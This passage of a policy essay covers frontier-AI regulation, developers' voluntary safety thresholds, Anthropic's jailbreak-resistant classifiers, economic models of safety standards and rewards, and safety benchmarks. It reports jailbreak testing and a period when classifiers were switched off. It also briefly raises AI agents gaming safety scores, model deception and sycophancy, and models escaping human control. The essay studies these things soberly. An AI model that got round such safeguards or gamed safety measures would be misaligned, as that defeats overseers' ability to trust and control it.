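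The fear that China will overtake the United States if rules slow American developers is harder to answer. Amodei would combine his rules with tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, and with better protection against theft and distillation, in which a rival trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. These measures might preserve the American lead, but they depend on enforcement in many countries. Delaying each model by two weeks for testing would use up much less of that lead than delaying it by six months, so cheaper and faster tests would make strict rules easier to defend. Foreign companies might also have to follow such rules, since the EU's apply to any developer that offers a model there.

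Howell (2026) objects in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that managing risks in the industries that use AI matters as much as regulating developers, who can't do everything. A hospital regulator knows more than an AI company about what could hurt a patient, but no industry regulator supervises a criminal who uses a chatbot to plan an attack, and only the developer can change how the model learns. Howell's point is a good reason to regulate both developers and the industries that use AI, rather than leave frontier models alone.

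### Federal pre-emption and voluntary promises

American developers can't be sure that the state laws will last. Under the US Constitution, Congress can pre-empt state laws, or replace them with a federal law. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) notes that the federal government may also challenge some of the state laws under Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025. The order can't cancel a state law by itself, so a challenge would have to succeed in court.

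The main bill in Congress, a June 2026 draft called the Great American AI Act, would impose federal duties and pre-empt some state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the bill's requirements for frameworks closely track the state laws. Haug Partners' *AI Regulation in Development?* explains that a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would oversee audits of developers, and that states could no longer regulate how companies develop models.

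A single national rule would save companies from following several slightly different ones, and it could introduce audits in every state. It would also prevent states from trying stricter rules. California's early exhaust limits gave Congress and carmakers experience that later helped the whole country. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* would let federal law pre-empt state law only if the federal law met minimum conditions, and only for the specific functions it took over. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed.

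Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Trump can veto their bills. One professor Stanton interviewed expects the administration to veto them. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, hopes the threat of a veto will lead to lighter rules instead.

For now, the administration prefers voluntary commitments. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" on 29 September 2026. It calls for independent audits and strong internal controls. Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes it as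 a step towards self-regulation that leaves other questions open. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms more critically as telling companies to police themselves.

A voluntary promise can still change what companies do, particularly if employees and customers hold them to it, but the record of earlier promises is mixed. Researchers graded companies on the commitments they had made to the White House in 2023. For the security of model weights, the average score was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. The grades relied on public evidence, so some companies may have done more than they disclosed.

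Uncertainty about the law may slow invention. A firm developing a better way to audit frontier models could count on customers in Illinois from 2028, unless Congress pre-empted the state's audit requirement first. A federal law might guarantee the firm a larger market or leave it with none. Until the law is clearer, a team that can prepare whatever documents are required is the safer investment.

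## Safety thresholds that AI developers set for themselves

The safety frameworks that European and American laws now require began as voluntary promises. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. They all contain some form of "if-then" commitment, which says that if a model has a certain capability, the company must have a certain safeguard in place before releasing it, and in some cases before training it further. For example, if a model can give real help to someone with a basic science degree who wants to make a biological weapon, the required safeguard might be a filter that such a person can't get past.

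One aim of these thresholds was to make developers invent safer technology. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, the Anthropic employee who led a later rewrite of the company's policy recalls that the first goal was to create "forcing functions" that would make developers work urgently on reducing risks.

An if-then promise resembles a technology-forcing standard because it requires a safeguard that did not exist when the promise was made. In 2023, no developer had a filter that could withstand determined attackers. The exhaust limits of 1970 had to be met by a set date, but an if-then promise must be met once the model becomes capable enough, so a company that improves its models faster has less time to build the safeguard. The company also writes the rule, tests itself against it and can change it. If it breaks the promise, it may lose staff, customers and public trust, but the promise itself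 carries no fine.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Level 3 had a security standard to stop people from stealing a model's weights, and a deployment standard to stop users from getting help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's published history of the policy (2026) shows that by October 2024 its teams were building four layers of protection to meet the deployment standard. These would be access controls, classifiers to screen requests and answers, slower monitoring of conversations afterwards, and quick repair of any weakness found.

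The classifiers were the main invention. Researchers write a "constitution", a set of rules on which content is forbidden and which is allowed. A language model uses the rules to write many examples of both, and the researchers train the classifiers on these examples. One classifier checks the user's request, and another reads the answer as the model writes it and can cut the answer off. To cover a new danger, the researchers change the rules and retrain the classifiers.

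*Constitutional Classifiers* reported the first results in January 2025, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* described the successor classifiers a year later. A jailbreak is a way to get a model to break its rules, and a universal jailbreak works on nearly every forbidden question.

| | First classifiers | Successors |
|---|---|---|
| Automated attacks | 4.4% succeeded, against 86% without classifiers | Not directly comparable |
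| Attacks by people | No universal jailbreak of an early version in about 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak that answered all eight test questions in reasonable detail, in about 1,700 hours |
| Users' requests refused | An extra 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | The lowest of the systems compared |

The first classifiers would refuse about 3,800 more requests per million than before, while the successors would refuse about 500 per million in total. The successors save computing power by starting with a very simple check called a linear probe, which uses signals inside the model while it answers. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a larger classifier.

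The first result was less impressive than it looks because the version that withstood 3,000 hours of attacks also refused far too many harmless requests. Anthropic tested the more practical version mainly with automated attacks. When it invited the public to attack that version in February 2025, four people got answers to all eight forbidden questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. But the later systems were harder to defeat, refused fewer requests and cost less to run, so they were a real technical advance.

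The policy required strong filters, but customers gave Anthropic a reason to make them cheap to run and precise. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a later example. The company launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology questions diverted to a less capable model, because waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. Anthropic then rewrote the constitution and retrained the classifier, which diverted about 85 percent fewer biology questions as a result. Fable 5 still diverted professional questions in fields such as virology and toxicology. A developer can thus meet a threshold with a crude safeguard at first, then invent a better one because the crude one annoys paying customers.

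### Did the policy cause the invention?

When it announced the third version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the policy "did incentivize us to develop stronger safeguards", and gave the classifiers as its example. The timing is consistent with this claim. The policy appeared in September 2023, and Anthropic was building the classifiers by October 2024. It activated level 3 in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, as a precaution, because it wasn't sure whether the model had crossed the threshold.

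But Anthropic has an interest in showing that its policy worked. The same concern about weapons could also have led it both to write the policy and to build the classifiers. Amodei describes recruitment as another motive, saying that candidates choose Anthropic because of its safety practices. He asks new recruits to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the same practices.

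The best comparison would be with developers that had no such threshold. Meta released Llama Guard, a model that screens both requests and answers, in December 2023, more than a year before it published a safety framework. OpenAI had offered a tool for detecting harmful text since 2022. So the basic idea of a filter did not depend on an if-then promise. Anthropic added a way to train filters quickly from written rules and made them much more resistant to people who keep trying to defeat them. Level 3 required this resistance, which neither earlier tool had to provide.

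The comparison is limited because the leading developers soon had similar policies. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that some companies have since added classifiers against biological weapons. Those companies may have added the classifiers because of their frameworks, because Anthropic had published a method that worked, or because their own models had become more dangerous.

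Comparing different parts of Anthropic's own policy may be a better test. Level 3 also required stronger security. On 14 May 2025, eight days before activating level 3, Anthropic narrowed that security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. Previously, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. For still higher levels, Anthropic concluded that one company might be unable to put the necessary safeguards in place alone, and it rewrote the policy before its models reached those levels.

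Hart found that firms innovate when they can see a technical route to compliance, and otherwise lobby or sue. Anthropic could see a route to better classifiers and invented them. Where it saw no route, it didn't need to lobby because it could change the rule itself. The policy probably led Anthropic to develop stronger classifiers sooner, but it didn't produce comparable inventions for harder problems.

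### How the promises changed

Anthropic always described its policy as a document that would change. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. By 2026, much of that commitment had become a recommendation to the whole industry.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
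| October 2024 | Tests for dangerous abilities every six months instead of every three | Looser |
| March 2025 | A new threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes | Tighter |
| May 2025 | No required protection against sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| February 2026 | Company plans separated from industry recommendations; regular risk reports added | Looser duties, more disclosure |
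| April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, can request outside reviews | Tighter |
| May 2026 | A reworded threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Looser, according to a critic |

Some of these changes were reasonable. Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests after finishing one round three days late, and argued that rushing made the tests worse. But when a company misses its own deadline and then extends it, outsiders can't easily tell whether the original rule needed correcting or the company just wanted to avoid it.

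The condition about competitors also grew over time. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes an October 2024 footnote in which Anthropic said it might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, because its own models would then add little to the total risk. This reasoning is central to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which says that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. It now promises to follow its stricter recommendations only where it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

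OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. Its revised *Preparedness Framework* lets the company adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Two of the leading developers can therefore cite a competitor's weaker safeguards as grounds for relaxing their own. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the dangerous abilities that the framework covers, and said it would address that risk through its usage rules and other means.

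A threshold's wording can matter as much as the safeguard attached to it. Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons once covered models that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. It now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that its models may significantly help people trying to make these weapons but do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic says the new wording follows the danger more closely. The critic thezvi objects that it leaves out other ways a model could help.

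All that remains of the classifier promise is a commitment in version 3.4 to keep filters at least as robust as Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, which the company has already improved on. The rule stops Anthropic from falling below that level, much as the interim exhaust limits kept catalytic converters in cars while Congress postponed the final ones, but it no longer requires any improvement.

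Anthropic replaced some of the old duties with public goals that it grades itself. One goal was to find weaknesses in its weapons classifiers at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders who can earn rewards for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company built an automated system to do this, compared it with the outsiders' findings from April to September 2026, and met the goal about three months early. The system counts as safety innovation because it makes a danger easier to measure. But Anthropic already had a technical path in mind when it picked the goal, and might have built the system without it.

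*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis by GovAI, says it is better for a company to admit its constraints than to retain promises it won't follow. It also warns that other developers may use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

### The pause and the delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers were good enough for more capable models. Separately, the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei may extend the delay if progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory by then.

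Pausing releases gives Anthropic a strong reason to invent, since a better classifier would let it start selling the models. The training delay gives a weaker reason, because it lasts at least six weeks whatever the researchers achieve. But the delay does free some people to do the work. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance its models to alignment and related projects. Even 100 people doing this for only six weeks would contribute about 12 person-years of work.

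The six-week delay will probably do little to postpone dangerous AI. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) cites a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which predicts that the delay will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The predicted effect is small largely because other research continues during the delay, and Anthropic can use what its researchers learn when pretraining starts in January.

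Lifland expects more from Anthropic's experiment of waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The median forecast is that continuing this practice as AI takes over more of its own development would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. These forecasts depend heavily on the group's assumptions about how AI speeds up research. They also cover only the length of the delay, not whether Anthropic will use the extra time to invent better safeguards.

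Outsiders may find it hard to tell how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had finished a round of pretraining and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a sham. The release pause is harder to explain that way, since it holds back products that Anthropic could otherwise sell.

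Anthropic had gone public 11 days before the announcement, raising $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Its shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The rise may mean that investors value caution, but share prices can rise for many reasons. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) suggests that a harder test is whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

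### What a law would add

A law would make it harder for a developer to weaken its own safety threshold. Suppose that holding back a finished model costs a developer $10 million a day in lost sales, plus $15 million a day from losing customers to a rival that isn't waiting. Inventing a safeguard that avoids a 30-day wait would then be worth $750 million to the developer. Rewriting the threshold to allow the release would be worth the same amount and cost almost nothing. If the threshold were set by law, the developer couldn't rewrite it, though it could still lobby to change the law.

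If the law also made the rival wait, the cost would fall to $10 million a day, because customers would have no newer model to switch to. The developer would then have less reason to fight the rule. It would still have a good reason to invent, because the first company to satisfy the regulator could win customers from companies still waiting. Neither company could cite the other's carelessness as a reason to relax its own precautions. But a national law would not bind developers that operate only abroad, so some competitive pressure would remain.

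Existing laws provide only part of this, because California lets a developer revise the framework it has to follow. Anthropic also uses a separate document to comply with such laws, so a state may not be able to enforce a promise in its voluntary policy.

Outside checks might have caught a serious gap in Anthropic's protection. From May 2025 to April 2026, its weapons classifiers did not run on any conversations on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced roughly 133 million exchanges. According to The Next Web, a setting meant for internal use had turned off blocking and logging. Anthropic later searched the transcripts with another model, and its staff read the 62 high-risk ones that neither its own teams nor planned tests could account for. They found no clearly concerning misuse. But the company had rated the risk from its models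 "very low" in February 2026, while the gap was still open, and afterwards raised it to "low".

An inspector with a contractor's account could have found the problem by asking one question that the classifiers should have blocked. The results in *Constitutional Classifiers* could not have revealed it, because they measure how well the classifiers work when they are on. Anthropic now gives outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, which may help. But it invited them voluntarily, and as of August the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside audit of the risk reports.

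Even if the law set the thresholds, a regulator would struggle to tell when a model had crossed one. Anthropic found that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A regulator could require the safeguard unless a developer showed that a model didn't need it, which is roughly the rule Anthropic followed when it activated level 3.

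Lawmakers could also copy Japan's approach to fuel economy and make the performance of today's best classifiers the minimum for every frontier developer. That would spread a safeguard that only some companies have. Developers of open models couldn't meet the minimum with a separate filter, so they would have to invent protection that stays in the weights or stop releasing the models.

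## What economic models predict for AI safety rules and rewards

Many AI products involve two companies. A developer trains a general-purpose model, and another firm adapts it for a particular use, such as answering patients' questions. A minimum safety standard can apply to either company or to both. No government has yet had such a standard in force long enough to show how the companies would divide the safety work, so researchers have built mathematical models of it. These mathematical models can show which effects are possible and what they depend on, but their numbers are not forecasts.

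### A weak standard that makes products less safe

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) considers one developer and one firm that adapts the developer's AI model. The developer first brings the model to safety level x, and the adapting firm then raises it to y, the safety level of the finished product. The product earns revenue r for each unit of safety, and the developer receives a share d of the revenue.

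developer's profit = d × r × y − c₀ × x²

adapting firm's profit = (1 − d) × r × y − c₁ × (y − x)²

The numbers c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety work is for each company. Because the amount of safety work is squared, each extra unit costs more than the last. Either company can walk away, in which case both earn nothing.

Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1 and the companies split the revenue equally, so d is 0.5. Without a rule, each company adds 0.25 units of safety, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The table compares this outcome with three possible rules.

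| Minimum standard | Developer's work (x) | Product's safety (y) | Developer's profit | Adapting firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Adapting firm must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Adapting firm must reach 1.0 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and adapting firm 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The standard of 0.4 is below the safety level the product already had, yet it causes safety to fall by a fifth. Under the rule, if the developer does no safety work, the adapting firm has to reach 0.4 alone, and it does so because it still earns slightly more than it would by leaving the market. The developer loses some revenue but saves its entire safety budget. Without the rule, the developer could not have shifted the work this way, because the adapting firm would have added only 0.25.

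With these numbers, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 on the adapting firm alone reduces safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that a standard with this effect exists whenever the two companies share revenue. In their own example, the companies also renegotiate their revenue split after the regulator announces a standard of 0.49. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49, and the developer ends up with about 88 percent of the revenue.

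Standards on both companies can double the product's safety and raise both profits by a third. The companies could not have reached this outcome through promises alone. If the developer voluntarily did 0.5 units of work, the adapting firm would earn most by stopping at 0.75, which would leave the developer with a profit of only 0.125. The rule makes each company's promise believable. This is another way the strong Porter hypothesis could be true, but the regulator has to choose the levels well. If both standards were 50% stricter, profits would fall back to where they started, and if they were more than twice as strict, both companies would leave.

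A strict standard on the adapting firm alone also gets the product to 1.0, but the developer then takes all the profit.

Laufer and colleagues also let the companies invest in performance, and solved almost 50,000 versions of this larger game by computer. If safety work makes performance cheaper to improve, companies subject to standards invest in both and exceed the safety minimum. If it makes performance more expensive to improve, they invest less in performance.

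The backfiring result applies to rules that cover only the industries that use AI, especially rules with a low standard. The frontier laws now in force mainly bind developers, so they don't create this problem. The economic model also assumes that customers pay more for a safer product. This assumption is reasonable when the risk is that a medical chatbot gives wrong advice, but much less so when the risk is that an AI model helps a stranger plan an attack.

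### One developer and many customers

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a developer that sells several competing firms access to its AI model. One example is travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The firms bear the cost of such accidents, and both they and the developer can reduce that cost by training the model on more safety data.

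a firm's cost per unit of output = a + b ÷ N^p

N = f + n^t

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b is the size of the accident costs that more data can reduce. N is the effective amount of safety data, and p sets how quickly accidents become rarer as N grows. f is the data the firm collects itself, and n is the developer's data, counting the model's original safety as 1. The exponent t, between 0 and 1, reflects that general data is less useful for a firm's particular task than the firm's own data.

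Suppose there are ten firms, p is 1, t is 0.5, and every unit of data costs 1 to collect. Accidents cost each firm 100 ÷ N in lost profit, and the model is worth 22 to each firm before accident and data costs. Each firm wants N to be 10, because any data beyond that costs more than the accidents it prevents. The firm counts the developer's data toward that 10 and collects the rest.

The developer's data reduces how much data each firm has to collect, but the developer has to bargain with each firm over a fee. If it gets half of each firm's gain, it collects only 6.25 units. Collecting 25 units would cost it another 18.75 and save the ten firms a total of 25, of which it would receive only 12.5. The developer therefore doesn't collect the extra data, even though the eleven companies together would gain from it.

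| Rule | Developer's data (n) | Each firm's data (f) | Effective total (N) | Developer's profit | Ten firms' combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.25 | 7.5 | 10 | 17.3 | 22.5 |
| Developer must collect 25 | 25 | 5 | 10 | 11 | 35 |
| Developer must collect 100 | Developer leaves | | | | |
| Firms must reach a total of 12 | 6.25 | 9.5 | 12 | 15.6 | 20.8 |
| Firms must reach a total of 20 | Firms stop using the model | | | | |

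The moderate rule for the developer raises combined profits from about 40 to 46, but the finished products are no safer because the firms collect less themselves. A rule for the developer makes the products safer only if it demands more than the firms would have wanted anyway. Requiring firms to reach 12 improves safety but somewhat lowers everyone's profits. Very strict rules end the use of the model.

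With many more customers, the developer's underinvestment does reduce safety. If there were 100 firms and the other numbers were unchanged, the developer would collect about 184 units and the firms none, for an effective total of 13.6. If the developer could charge for the whole gain, it would collect 292 units, for an effective total of 17.1.

A weak standard can't backfire in Tsoy's model, as it can in Laufer and colleagues'. Tsoy attributes the difference to their simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. In Laufer and colleagues' model, an unregulated adapting firm adds the same amount whatever the developer does, so a standard gives the developer a new way to shift work onto the firm. In Tsoy's model, the firms already make up any shortfall to reach 10, so a standard of 8 changes nothing. The firms also negotiate the fee after the developer has invested. A developer that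 invested less would have a less valuable model to sell, and a stricter standard makes the developer's data at least as valuable to the firms as before.

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only common, smaller errors that become predictably rarer with more training. A travel agency has no reason to pay the developer to stop criminals from using the same underlying model to design a weapon. Tsoy also assumes that regulators can enforce their rules perfectly.

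Neither model includes invention. Companies buy more or less safety at a cost that the equations fix in advance, so a rise in safety investment could come entirely from companies adopting existing methods. A strict standard would make a cheaper method more valuable to them, but the models can't show whether anyone would find one.

### Rewards while the right standard is unknown

Tsoy finds that subsidies, which taxpayers or the industry have to fund, can raise both safety investment and profits. Arbel (2026) makes a broader case for rewards in *Catalytic Regulation*, arguing mainly that nobody yet knows enough about making AI safe to write a good standard. Rewards could pay for that knowledge now, and governments could use it to write better rules later. Rewards are also easier to pass in the United States while the federal government opposes most AI regulation.

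Arbel proposes a tax credit for safety research and another, perhaps worth 10 percent of the price of a model, for customers who buy certified systems. Companies with good safety records would get preference for government contracts and faster security clearances. Inventors could patent safety methods but would have to license them to rivals on fair terms. About three organisations a year would receive a presidential medal, which would appeal to researchers' desire for recognition.

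One of his examples is Volvo, which introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959 and let its rivals copy it, years before American law required belts. It shows that a company can invent safer technology without a mandate. But most American motorists did not wear belts in 1970, so the invention alone did not protect them.

*Racing to Safety*, a law review article by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel that develops the tax proposal, estimates that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times more on making systems powerful than on making them safe. Such companies can afford safety research without a subsidy, but Arbel argues that a tax credit would influence where a research director sends the next team of engineers or batch of chips. OpenAI, for instance, promised one of its safety teams 20 percent of the computing power it had secured, but the team got 1 or 2 percent.

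A credit that pays half the cost of research would affect three invented projects differently. Each costs 10.

| Value of the project to the developer | Without the credit | With the credit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Goes ahead | Goes ahead, and taxpayers give the developer 5 for nothing |
| 6 | Does not | Goes ahead |
| 2 | Does not | Does not |

Only the middle project is a success for the policy. Research on preventing misuse may often resemble the last one. To limit windfalls, ARI's *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025) proposes paying only for spending above the previous year's level. Developers would also have to publish their results, with exceptions for security, and maintain a public safety policy.

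### What the orphan-drug law achieved

Arbel bases the research credit on the American Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which encourages companies to develop drugs for diseases with too few patients to be profitable. The law originally paid half the cost of clinical trials through a tax credit. *The Orphan Drug Act at 35* (Bagley, Berger and colleagues, 2019) reports that American regulators approved 10 of these orphan drugs in the decade before the law and 274 between 2006 and 2015. Half of all approved orphan drugs were the first of their kind.

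The rise in approvals doesn't measure the tax credit's effect. *A comprehensive study of the rare diseases and conditions* notes that companies can also get a waiver of regulators' fees and seven years of exclusive sales. Genetics made it easier to develop drugs for small groups of patients, and prices rose enough to make drugs for many rare diseases profitable. Bagley and colleagues doubt that the law still brings many drugs to market that companies would not have developed anyway. Congress halved the credit in 2017, when it cost about $2.3 billion.

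*Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization?* (Yin, 2006) isolated the law's effect better by comparing trials for rare diseases with trials for diseases slightly too common to qualify. The law increased the annual number of new trials for long-recognised rare diseases by an average of 68 percent. For the rarest diseases, the increase lasted only a few years, probably because companies were finishing drugs they had shelved.

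Yin (2008), in *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation*, explains that a research credit reduces the cost of research but doesn't increase sales, so it has less effect where potential revenue is small. For AI, this suggests that a research credit would do the least for safeguards that customers don't want to pay for, unless government contracts or another reward created demand.

Some companies also gamed the law, which covers diseases affecting fewer than 200,000 Americans, by dividing a more common disease into several "rare" ones. Yin estimates that about a quarter of the trials the law generated were of this kind. At least a tenth of the law's apparent effect came from trials that companies would have run anyway and had relabelled. Doctors prescribed the resulting drugs far more often than would be expected from the small official patient groups.

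A developer could similarly relabel work on a model's general abilities as safety research. Arbel proposes audits to address this. He also argues that developers already have strong reasons to invest in capabilities, so it would be irrational for them to risk their reputations on an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy. But a developer could relabel work without an elaborate scheme, for example by claiming the credit for teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably, which it would have done anyway to please customers. ARI's condition wouldn't prevent this if the developer relabelled a little more work each year.

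The drug law had two advantages that an AI credit would lack. Officials could check whether a disease met a patient-number threshold, though companies still gamed it. Companies also had to show the Food and Drug Administration in clinical trials that a drug worked before selling it, and no comparable trial exists for a new AI safety method.

Arbel believes that prestige is harder to game than a tax credit, because a company can't consistently fake the achievement needed to top a public leaderboard. Whether this is true depends on the tests behind the leaderboard. For years, European carmakers had excellent scores on official emissions tests while their cars emitted much more on the road.

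### Rewards and penalties in a race

The effect of a reward or penalty on one developer also depends on what its rivals do. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models two teams racing for a large prize. A careful team moves at speed 1, and a careless team moves at a higher speed, s. If a careless team wins or ties, a disaster wipes out its winnings with probability p.

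Two careless teams finish s times sooner than two careful ones, so they expect (1 − p) × s times as much of the prize per round of work as the careful teams do. If s is 1.5, both teams do better by being careless when the risk, p, is below 33 percent. A careless team also beats a careful one to the entire prize, so if teams tend to copy whoever is most successful, most will be careless until the risk reaches about 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, they would all be better off if they were all careful.

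In this middle range, penalties that slow careless teams usually work at least as well as rewards that speed up careful ones. Below 33 percent, effective penalties also discourage risks that are worth taking in the model, while rewards do not. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when the risk is unknown, and that penalties may be better when it is clearly high.

For frontier AI, this conclusion depends too much on the model's assumption that a disaster costs only the careless team its winnings. Under that assumption, even a 30 percent chance of disaster can be a good gamble. If a disaster also killed bystanders, society would want careful teams at much lower levels of risk. The rewards in the model also come from other teams and make careful teams faster, whereas a tax credit for safety research might not.

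*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds an option for teams to promise to be careful. Only teams that break a promise are punished, and the most successful teams that promise are careful only if their rival promises too. This produces the outcome the model treats as best at every level of risk. Anthropic's promise to follow its stricter recommendations only when competitors do the same is similar, except that nobody can fine Anthropic for breaking it.

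Another race model, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, finds that subsidising the more careful developer typically helps if its rival thinks there is almost no danger. If the rival is only slightly less careful, it may be better to subsidise the rival.

People playing such a game react strongly to one another. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), paired volunteers chose between safe development, which moved them one step a round, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. Players who always chose the unsafe option and then won or tied faced up to a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of a setback, depending on the version of the game. Players were no more careful at 90 percent than at 60. They were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and generally also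 when they were behind.

Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these reactions only after their planned tests had found nothing, so another experiment needs to confirm them. Volunteers playing for small sums may also behave differently from a company with lawyers and a board. If developers react the same way, a rule that credibly binds all of them could make each one more careful, even without a larger penalty.

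### Is the target now harder to define than to reach?

Standards and rewards both need a way to measure safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues combined models' results on tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, then checked how closely it tracked scores on safety benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models' safety. They reported that many of these benchmarks mostly track general capability, so more capable models score higher even if nobody has worked specifically on safety.

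Suppose this year's model scores 80 on a safety benchmark, up from 60 for last year's model, and a model of its general ability would be expected to score 78. Only 2 of the 20 points gained suggest progress on safety beyond what came with general ability. The public still benefits if capable models make fewer mistakes, but a prize for reaching 80 would mostly pay for work the developer was doing anyway. A minimum standard of 75 would soon require no extra safety work, because an ordinary new model would pass it.

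A regulator could instead reward the 2 points above the expected score. That would be more accurate, but 2 points could easily be chance, and a developer could still train its model for that test. Some dangers, such as knowledge that would help someone make a weapon, also grow with capability, and a benchmark average can hide them. In April 2026, Arbel still cited the overlap between safety and capability scores as a reason governments can't yet write clear standards.

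Since then, AI systems have become good at reducing failures that researchers can already measure. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents at Anthropic had reduced ten such failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

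A developer could meet a measurable safety standard much more cheaply by setting many agents to work on it. This would also make a bad measure more dangerous, because the agents could search just as hard for ways to improve the score without making the model safer. Success on small models also doesn't prove that the same methods work on frontier models, which are better at recognising tests.

AI systems are much worse at judging which safety research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, also published in August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 percent of the time, against an estimated 77 percent for humans. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored close to the 50 percent expected from guessing and one scored below it.

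With only 92 pairs, a guesser's score would typically differ from 50 percent by about 5 points, so a score slightly below 50 percent may be due to chance. The gap between the newer models and the human estimate is too large to be due to chance. But the labels are experts' opinions about proposals, not evidence of which ones worked, and by the same estimate humans disagree with them almost a quarter of the time.

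For failures that researchers can measure, defining the right target now seems harder than reaching it, but both are still hard for the most serious risks. Researchers have no accepted measure of whether a highly capable model would try to escape human control, so they can't tell how close any method comes to preventing it.

Governments could therefore use some of Arbel's rewards to improve safety tests. They could, for example, pay anyone who shows that a model with a good safety score still behaves dangerously in realistic use. Officials could check the result by repeating the demonstration, so they would not have to predict which research proposal will succeed. The developer could then fix the failure, and the regulator could use the demonstration to improve its test for the next model.
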